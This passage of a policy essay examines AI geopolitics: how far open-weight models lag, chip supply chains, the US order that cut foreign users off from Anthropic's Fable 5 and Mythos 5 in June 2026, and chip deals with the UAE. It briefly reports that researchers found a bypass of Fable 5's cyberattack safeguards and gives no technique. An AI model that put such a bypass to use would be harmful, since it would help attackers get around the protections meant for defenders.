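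After that, a user who keeps downloading new open-weight models stays roughly 8 points behind, if developers keep releasing them. A user who keeps the same model falls another 14 points behind each year, and is 22 points behind after one year.

These figures apply to users who can run the largest open-weight models or who trust someone else to run them. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's estimates for smaller machines, which use a different index. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it. A small hospital that had to run its own replacement would lose much more capability than a ministry with a data centre.

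The lag is also longer in some kinds of work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged the same model well below the strongest closed American ones. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of six to seven months for a later model, GLM-5.3. A defender who is half a year behind may face attacks that its own tools cannot find.

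For much other work, the lost points may not matter. RedMonk, an analyst firm, argues that users care whether a model is good enough and that open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026, @IT reports. A ministry that drafts letters could use a model that scores 8 points lower without its correspondents noticing. A shrinking lead therefore weakens a threat against routine uses of AI, which make up most of what hospitals and tax offices do, but an army or a bank under attack remains exposed.

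A dominant power that expects its lead in AI to fade has mixed incentives. Ikenberry argues that such a power has a reason to accept limits while it is strong, but it may prefer to press its demands while it still has leverage.

### Does conquest pay?

Athens needed rowers and tribute, and the Manchus wanted Korean rice and soldiers. How much a power can extract from a conquered people depends on how much it needs their cooperation. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman argued that a ruthless conqueror can exploit modern industrial societies surprisingly easily. They produce far more than their people need to survive. Workers who depend on wages and bought food cannot hold out for long, and a small force can use the railways, telephones and tax offices to control a large population. Germany took more than a third of France's national income in 1943.

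Resistance in the Ruhr in 1923 failed for similar reasons. When France and Belgium occupied this German coal district to collect unpaid reparations, miners and railwaymen stopped work, and the German government printed money to support them. The strike and the currency both collapsed that autumn. The occupiers eventually took coal and cash worth more than the occupation had cost them.

Stephen Brooks replied in *Producing Security* (2005) that the richest economies no longer work like this. A guard can measure how much coal a miner digs but not how hard a software engineer is thinking. Skilled people can emigrate, and repression discourages the exchange of ideas their work depends on. Multinational firms have also spread production over many countries, so a conqueror of one country would control only part of the production process. Brooks accepted that conquest could still be profitable where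 wealth came from raw materials. His argument is largely compatible with Liberman's, because Liberman's evidence came mostly from coal, steel and farming before 1945 and from Soviet rule in Eastern Europe.

Automation could undo part of what Brooks described. An occupier might pay to keep a conquered region's population alive and to station troops there.

| Imaginary figures, € billion a year | Mines and steelworks | Skilled work, half-hearted | Skilled work, automated |
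|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Upkeep of the population | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Garrison | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Conqueror's gain | 40 | −10 | 30 |

Skilled workers can make conquest unprofitable by withholding effort. If AI does their work, they lose that protection, and the occupier can spend less than 40 on the population without losing output. AI could also make the garrison cheaper by monitoring messages and streets. No economy runs this way today, and the third column assumes that the conqueror controls the AI. If the factories run on a closed model from a third country, that country's government can shut them down after the conquest.

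A power that needs no one's labour may leave others alone, as China mostly left Korea alone after 1644. It may also be more willing to remove people who are in its way. The Qing wanted security from the Zunghars and had no use for their labour, so they had one less reason to spare them. When dependent people lose their economic value, the power loses a motive to conquer them and a motive to treat them decently. On balance, this makes domination more likely wherever the power wants something else that the dependents have, such as land, minerals or a military position.

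### Chip plants, mines and data centres

AI models can be moved anywhere, but the machines that make and run them are in particular places. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest circuits on chips. The chipmaker TSMC has its main plants in Taiwan, and Japanese firms supply much of the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use.

The United States needs the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to help keep advanced chips from China. Chatham House notes that controls leave gaps when governments act alone, which gives these three some influence over American policy. That influence is limited. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China under American pressure. If it threatened to withhold machines from American chipmakers, Washington could cut off the light sources that ASML builds in San Diego. Taiwan relies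 on American arms, and TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, where each new plant makes Taiwan a little easier to replace as a chip supplier.

TSMC's plants are also a good test of Brooks's argument. The company's chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that nobody could control TSMC by force, because the plants depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. An invader would probably gain very little from them. But it could deny their output to everyone else, and a government that wanted to narrow the American lead might consider that reason enough to invade.

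Control over materials can also fade once a government uses it. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened exports to South Korea of three chemicals that chipmakers need. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their plants running with existing stocks and other suppliers, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. China's restrictions on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, were more effective. China began to require export licences for several of them in April 2025, and a shortage of magnets soon stopped a Ford plant in Chicago for about a week. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May and lifted the restriction in July, after China agreed to speed up the licences. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and other countries could not build enough refineries in those three months to replace its supply.

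Countries with spare electricity also have something to offer. Yew and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged Japan to generate more power for AI. A host government can refuse land and grid connections, or switch off the power. Its bargaining position is fairly weak before construction, when developers can choose among many hosts, and stronger once the data centres are full of expensive chips.

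Hosting a data centre gives a country only limited independence. An American owner remains under Washington's authority wherever its servers are. The data centre can also become a military target. After war broke out between the United States and Iran in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, in what Gupta calls the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. The centres served customers on different sides of world politics. An army that captures an oilfield can pump the oil, but bombing a data centre only destroys computing capacity. The models survive because their developers have copies elsewhere. Customers can move to another region if their own laws allow their data to leave the country. Governments that keep all their data at home for the sake of independence could therefore suffer most from such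 an attack.

### Sovereign oil and sovereign AI

Nvidia, Microsoft and others now sell governments "sovereign" AI, usually a data centre in the country with promises of local control. Yew and colleagues compare this to the oil concessions held by the Anglo-Persian Oil Company in Iran and the American firm Aramco in Saudi Arabia. A concession gave a foreign company the exclusive right to pump a country's oil for decades in return for a royalty. Aramco spoke of partnership and modernisation and hired historians to tell its story. In Iran, the company answered disputes over money with complicated royalty formulas, which kept the argument focused on how to divide the profits rather than who should control the oil.

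Iran nationalised its oil in 1951. British technicians left, Britain threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and within two years production had fallen by more than nine-tenths. In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. A group of foreign companies then took over running the industry in return for half the profits. But the oil was still in Iran, and oil-producing countries got better terms as they learned the business and found other buyers. Saudi Arabia, for example, had bought out Aramco's American owners by 1980.

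A state that buys AI has no deposit of this kind. It can seize a data centre, but the chips will age, Nvidia will not replace them, and the developer can delete or lock a closed model. Yew and colleagues accept that oil companies came to buy a resource from the host, whereas AI companies offer to supply one. They answer that the host still gives up energy, labour and data, and Huang has called a country's data a natural resource. But data is a poor substitute for oil, because a developer that has copied it once need not come back for more, and can usually train a good model without any one country's data.

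The comparison with oil works better for skills. British oil companies trained local workers to operate equipment but seldom to run the business, and engineering and research stayed abroad. After nationalisation, the producers still needed foreign experts. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, partly on its own tools. Using its NeMo software for a commercial service requires a licence, which starts at $4,500 a year for each chip. At that price, an operator with 1,000 chips would pay $4.5 million a year. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much of this training would still be useful with another supplier's products. They take the idea from Aramco, which now scores its suppliers on the research they do in Saudi Arabia and the wages they pay Saudis.

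States that buy AI resemble the oil importers of 1973 more than the producers. That October, Arab states stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands. The embargo failed to isolate either country, because oil companies sent them oil from elsewhere and spread the shortage among all importers. Western governments then agreed to hold stocks equal to 90 days of imports. A country that loses access to a closed AI model cannot get the same model from another seller, and it cannot stockpile the model's answers as it can stockpile oil. It can store an open-weight model, which is not used up but falls further behind the most capable models every month.

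## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two AI models

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two closed models the company had released three days earlier. Customers everywhere lost access that day. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls the order the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model. The government did not consult its allies, and its dispute was with Anthropic, not with a foreign state.

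### From voluntary review to shutdown

Anthropic had announced an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in April. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic let only the US government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies test it, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The law firm HSF Kramer describes this arrangement but confuses the model with Mythos 5, which came out in June.

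On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that a developer gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Security agencies had until 1 August to devise a classified test to decide which models the review covers. Developers may also work with the government to choose the trusted partners, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Trump stated in the order that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

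A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer because its users are supposed to be defenders. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it. A day of tense calls between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ended without agreement.

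The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but left its older models on.

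G7 leaders met in the French Alps the following week. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, but Britain did not get one. An unnamed American official called the idea "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), which relays a New York Post report. A single anonymous source is weak evidence of the reasoning.

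On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He listed them in an annex to his letter, and the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie 2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
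| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Listed American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | The listed organisations, with others still under discussion |

### An export that never leaves the server

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to go abroad. It usually does so by publishing a rule, but it can also tell a single company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Lutnick's letter instead covered everyone in the world who was not an American citizen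 or lawful permanent resident.

He cited two legal provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One covers exports that could help military intelligence in a fixed group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, so it is an odd basis for denying access to a Canadian. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. In a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of the House of Representatives asked whether Commerce had first consulted other agencies and notified the public, as they believed this second provision required.

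The deemed-export rule covers foreigners inside the United States. If an American engineer in Seattle gives controlled source code to a Canadian colleague in the same office, the law counts it as an export to Canada.

All this assumes that something is exported, and it is hard to say what a user of a closed model receives that would count as an export. Among the candidates Rozenshtein considers, the weights are clearly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who handle them, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. The model's answers, another candidate, could count if they contained information necessary for building or using something already under export control, such as tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to block all answers, including a hospital's scan reports, the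 government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

The remaining candidate is access itself, where the government's legal case looks weakest. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that technology is not released merely because someone could potentially see it. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Someone who sends a question to Fable 5 gets text back and never sees the weights. Commerce could answer that access lets rivals copy a model by distillation, as Anthropic itself accuses Chinese developers of doing. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, slowly and imperfectly.

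Congress also seems to have doubted that existing law reached that far. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology. Rozenshtein still finds the government's legal framework plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review calls the framework's backing novel and uncertain.

Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June. It argued that no statute gave the government this power and that Congress would have to grant so large a power clearly. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the same principle was central to the Supreme Court's February ruling against Trump's tariffs. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which may make the case moot. Even a legally doubtful order cuts off foreign users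 for a while, because a company with 90 minutes to comply has to obey before it can sue.

### How serious was the danger?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the most detailed account of the government's side, which Rozenshtein reports. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting a consumer product before safety. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

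The officials had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 gave the public access to the same underlying model, with only safeguards to prevent misuse. The officials had just seen one gap in those safeguards and could not rule out a worse one by that evening.

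Anthropic says the government gave it only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass of its safeguards, which had revealed minor software flaws. Before the launch, the company had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, and nobody had found a broad way around them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), results from the two weeks after the order showed that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. The company argued that withdrawing models over such narrow findings would, if applied as a general standard, stop nearly all new frontier releases.

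Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but its account has some support from the government side. The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, found both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company did find a weakness to repair, and it trained a new filter that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The filter took Anthropic and the government about two weeks, so the company could not have supplied it on the evening of the letter.

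Neither account explains well why officials left GPT-5.5 alone. Some observers suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell a safety concern from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. But within two weeks the government had also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, so a grudge cannot be the whole explanation. If it was part of the reason, a British hospital lost a model over an American dispute that it had no part in and could not settle.

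### Was the order aimed at allies?

French politicians from opposing parties read the order as a threat. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight", and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a "digital colony". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting.

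The direct harm was probably small. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short for anyone to build much on it, and foreign customers could return to the models they had used the week before. The episode is little evidence about what Keohane and Nye call vulnerability, since nobody had to adjust to a lasting loss. The same order would do more harm if it cut off a model that had run tax offices for two years.

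In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, who holds a chair in AI law at Grenoble, argues that the order singled out foreigners because of the statute the government used, not because Washington was targeting Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, Americans included. When it refused, they needed a legal tool, and no obvious one would stop Americans from using an American model at home. The law on economic emergencies requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. No agency can recall an AI model as a regulator recalls a medicine. Export control was the strongest power available, and it works by separating foreigners from Americans. On his reading, the government was content for everyone to lose access.

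He does not defend the order. Nationality was a poor filter for danger, since the order cut off a French engineer protecting a power station but not an American criminal. Washington also gave its allies no notice. He sees some irony in Europe's anger, though, because European governments have long argued that states should restrain unsafe AI.

His argument about 12 June is persuasive, but it fits the later events less well. By the time Starmer asked for an exemption, officials could have opened a channel for allied defenders, and the unnamed official's explanation was that America was protecting its technology. On 26 June Washington chose to put American organisations first. Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign Glasswing partners when Fable 5 returned. A government can have good reasons to begin with firms it knows and can prosecute. Still, the order of return is better evidence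 of where allies stand than the shutdown, which applied to everyone alike.

The two readings differ about Washington's intent, which matters for predicting what it will do next, but hardly about its power. Christakis accepts that one government could withdraw a frontier model from the whole world on undisclosed evidence. On Pettit's definition, that power is enough for domination, whatever the officials intended. Farrell and Newman had found that Washington lacked a ready means of ordering internet companies to shut other states out. Lutnick's letter supplied one for AI, at least until a court rules otherwise.

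Britain was in one way worse off than at Suez. In 1956 it could end the financial pressure by withdrawing its troops, and it did. In June 2026 only Anthropic could meet the American demands, so Starmer's government had to wait while the company did so.

### Why Washington relented

The best-documented reason the controls ended is that Anthropic gave the government much of what it wanted. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and the company's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious bypasses of those safeguards, and significant computing power for testing and research. Fortune (2026) reports that when the controls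 ended, Lutnick wrote that two weeks of joint work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests.

The new filter protected Fable 5, but the model with fewer safeguards came back first, and only for organisations that Commerce had listed. The filter alone therefore cannot explain the order in which the models returned. Starting with listed organisations is consistent with a real fear of misuse, since vetted defenders are less likely to carry out attacks. It also suggests that choosing the users mattered to officials as much as fixing the product.

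Other pressures are harder to weigh. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Rasser argues that Chinese models are cheaper and nearly as good, so each unpredictable interruption gives foreign customers a reason to switch. Both accounts of what Washington stood to lose are sensible, but neither is evidence of what Lutnick was thinking.

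Within days of the order, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that the order had taken good tools from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. The ban lasted another two weeks. The members of Congress and Legion challenged the order in the days before the partial release, so legal worry may have hastened it, although the talks with Anthropic were going on at the same time. Allied anger is the least likely explanation, because Washington refused the one concession an ally is known to have sought and then let American organisations back in first.

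All these pressures came within 18 days, and there is no similar case without one of them for comparison. The dates show that neither the experts' letter nor Starmer's request was enough when it was made, but not whether such protests made officials more willing to accept Anthropic's offer. Only the government's internal papers or candid testimony could settle that.

Washington used its control over the models to get commitments from an American company, but it seems to have held back from using it to get concessions from allies. Three days after the letter, Trump threatened France with a 100% tariff on its wine unless it dropped its tax on digital services, Human Events reported. He is not known to have offered France access to Fable 5 in return for dropping the tax, or to have asked any other ally for a concession in exchange for access. Perhaps officials wanted the affair over, or nobody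 thought of asking.

### Who chooses the users now

On the day of the partial release, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. The company said it did this at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users who had expected an open launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes those with access as a small set of American companies. OpenAI could not release the model widely until the administration approved it, and Axios reported that approval on 8 July.

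Critics from different political camps concluded that the voluntary review had become a licence in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation called it involuntary preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that after June no developer could treat a government request as optional. OpenAI's conduct fits that view, although a company might also agree to a short delay because it shares the government's concern.

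Anthropic had originally chosen which users could join Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies and other organisations could join. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays this report and the White House's reply that participation is voluntary. The two accounts could both be true if a developer can stay out but cannot choose its own partners once it joins.

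The rules for joining are obscure. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House had finished its framework for reviewing models by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In September a coalition of groups from left and right asked for it to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that large companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had not. That month The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies competing for places in a trusted-partner programme that people outside the administration did not understand.

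Secrecy hurts foreign applicants more than American ones. An American bank that fails to get on the list can complain to its senator. A foreign ministry may not know whether it is eligible, what would disqualify it or whom to ask. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one American political party early access to a model and refuses the other. No public rule would prevent an administration from treating two allied governments the same way, favoring the one that had pleased it, though no such case is known.

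The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says outsiders cannot tell whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain has the most to lose from such a ban, because its AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It may also have the best case for an exception. According to Rasser, CAISI has about 30 staff and has received some $30 million since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. Britain regained access to American nuclear laboratories in 1958 after building its own bombs, and its skill in testing models could give it a similar claim, although that skill did not get Starmer his exemption.

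Rasser wants Congress to replace ad hoc letters with an agency that has fixed procedures. It would check an urgent warning within 72 hours, publish written findings within 30 days and choose among remedies milder than a shutdown. Courts could review its orders, which would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. The agency and allied governments would recognise each other's evaluations. This would make an American cut-off slower and easier to predict, and would give allies some influence over the evidence, but the United States would still decide whether to cut them off.

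The administration has preferred promises from companies to new laws. On 29 September, leading developers signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord as having no formal means of enforcement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials set dates for auditors and board committees when they met the signatories on 3 December. These measures concern model safety and do not assure foreign users of access to the models.

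In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), they pledged to act together against economic coercion and supply disruptions, to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology, and to protect ports, energy and computer networks. VOA mentions no American promise to keep models available to the partners.

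## Chip exports: access sold on conditions

The US government has published most of its terms for selling AI chips, though the White House keeps its framework for reviewing AI models secret. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A year later it began to require licences for sales to about forty other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), partly because chips could reach China through them.

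### A published ranking of countries

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put every country into one of three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. About two dozen countries, including China and Russia, could buy none; most of them were under American arms embargoes. The rest, well over a hundred countries, had quotas. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models.

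A country in the middle group could import computing power equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count towards this quota. A government that aligned its export controls with Washington's could double the quota, and a company that met American security standards could apply for a larger allowance of its own. American cloud companies could build in these countries, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle country. A Polish hospital would have had all the chips it needed to run a model, but a Polish developer would have needed American approval to train a frontier model.

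The ranking put American allies in different groups. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group. Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states, all NATO members, were in the middle group with Israel, Switzerland and India. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also protested. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers.

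Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests at the time from industry and American partners and allies. The Commerce Department also complained that the rule would have demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status.

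The allies' protests probably helped end the rule, but Nvidia also wanted it gone, and Trump landed in Saudi Arabia that same day to announce technology deals. The open ranking made protest easier because each government could see which countries were placed above it, and those in the middle had the same grievance at the same time.

### What the UAE offered and what it got

The UAE had cheap energy, a lot of money and an ambitious AI company, G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. Its ties to China made American officials wary. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) relays a Financial Times report on a 2022 American intelligence assessment. According to the assessment, G42 had passed the Chinese company Huawei technology that later improved Chinese air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory".

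G42 began giving up Chinese technology before Trump returned to office. Under American pressure, it agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 also built a compliance system for its American chips, the Regulated Technology Environment, and secured approval for it under BIS guidelines, according to Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports*. In spring 2026 the State Department was still tying chip access to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

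Under a May 2025 framework, the UAE also promised to match its data centres at home with investment in American ones (Mondaq, *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, 2026). The UAE and US governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that, at full size, could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country now does (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

Deliveries were slow. In November 2025 Commerce allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, far fewer than the 100,000 a year the company had sought. By BIS's measure of computing power, a GB300 counts for more than two H100s, so this one approval exceeded the basic three-year quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given the whole country. But Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by July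 2026. Commerce had reportedly held back approvals until the UAE fulfilled its investment pledges.

The government then eased the rules for the UAE. In July, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into an export category with longstanding American allies. Emirati government agencies can now buy advanced chips without a licence. So can G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, but they must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply for licences again. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists eight American firms that also need no licence: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the UAE still needs one.

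American companies will control much of what these chips do. The best-known project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. G42 (2025) says it is building the cluster for OpenAI, in partnership with Oracle, Nvidia and others. The UAE supplies the land and power, so it could switch the cluster off, but it could not make OpenAI serve a customer Washington had barred.

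G42 may have more say over chips it buys for itself. But Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of the company, which would bring its other data centres under closer American authority too. The UAE would then have gained the freedom to buy chips partly by giving up some of its ability to refuse American orders about how they are used.

It is harder to see what the United States gained in July. The Federal Register text cites the UAE's help in the war against Iran and its large investments in America. Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concession on relations with China or Russia. The new rule even dropped limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres, because those limits were conditions of export licences that approved buyers no longer needed.

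Private money may also have influenced the decisions. According to a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff, Emirati officials and entities invested half a billion dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the inauguration, and the administration later took at least ten actions that benefited the UAE. The report comes from Trump's opponents, and the sequence of events doesn't prove that the investment secured the chips. The UAE's other offers could explain the same decisions. But when officials negotiate the terms in private, neither Congress nor a competing country can easily tell which offer influenced the decisions.

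The war also weakened the UAE's position. Just Security estimates that a six-month construction delay, 10% higher building costs and annual war insurance of 0.5% of the investment would probably make an Emirati data centre less profitable than an American one. The UAE has kept some alternatives open through its AI investment fund, MGX, which has put more money into a data centre near Paris anchored by Mistral, the French developer.

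Saudi Arabia made a similar offer and got less. Its state-backed company Humain spoke of 600,000 chips over three years, and in November 2025 it received the same approval as G42, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions*, 2025). *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) treats both approvals as part of American "compute diplomacy". Some of Humain's chips arrived that December, but Saudi Arabia got no equivalent of the July rule and still needs a licence for each purchase. Both countries had promised vast investments, so money alone cannot explain the difference. The UAE had backed the war more vocally, and its ruling family had closer business ties to the Trump family.

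### Supply in return for alignment

Washington also makes offers that are open to many countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign buyers, and the government backs selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order's stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

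A ministry with few engineers might reasonably prefer one contract to five, but if it later wanted to leave, it might have to replace its chips, models and applications all at once. Cheap government loans would make the package more attractive and so give the buyer more to lose by leaving, just as the high prices Germany paid for Bulgarian tobacco gave growers more to lose.

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership of governments that covers the whole supply chain from minerals to AI models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026 and India in February. Members agree to coordinate investment, protect sensitive technology and rely less on suppliers that might coerce them, by which the Americans chiefly mean China. The declaration does not oblige the United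 States to sell its partners anything.

Two of the founding members soon faced new controls despite having joined. In November 2026 BIS put Singapore on a list of countries with a high risk of passing chips on to China. The same rule barred Israeli chip designers from a status that lets designers avoid some licence checks. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for those without an existing approval.

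### The November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had banned exporting chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but had not stated clearly that this covered renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips.

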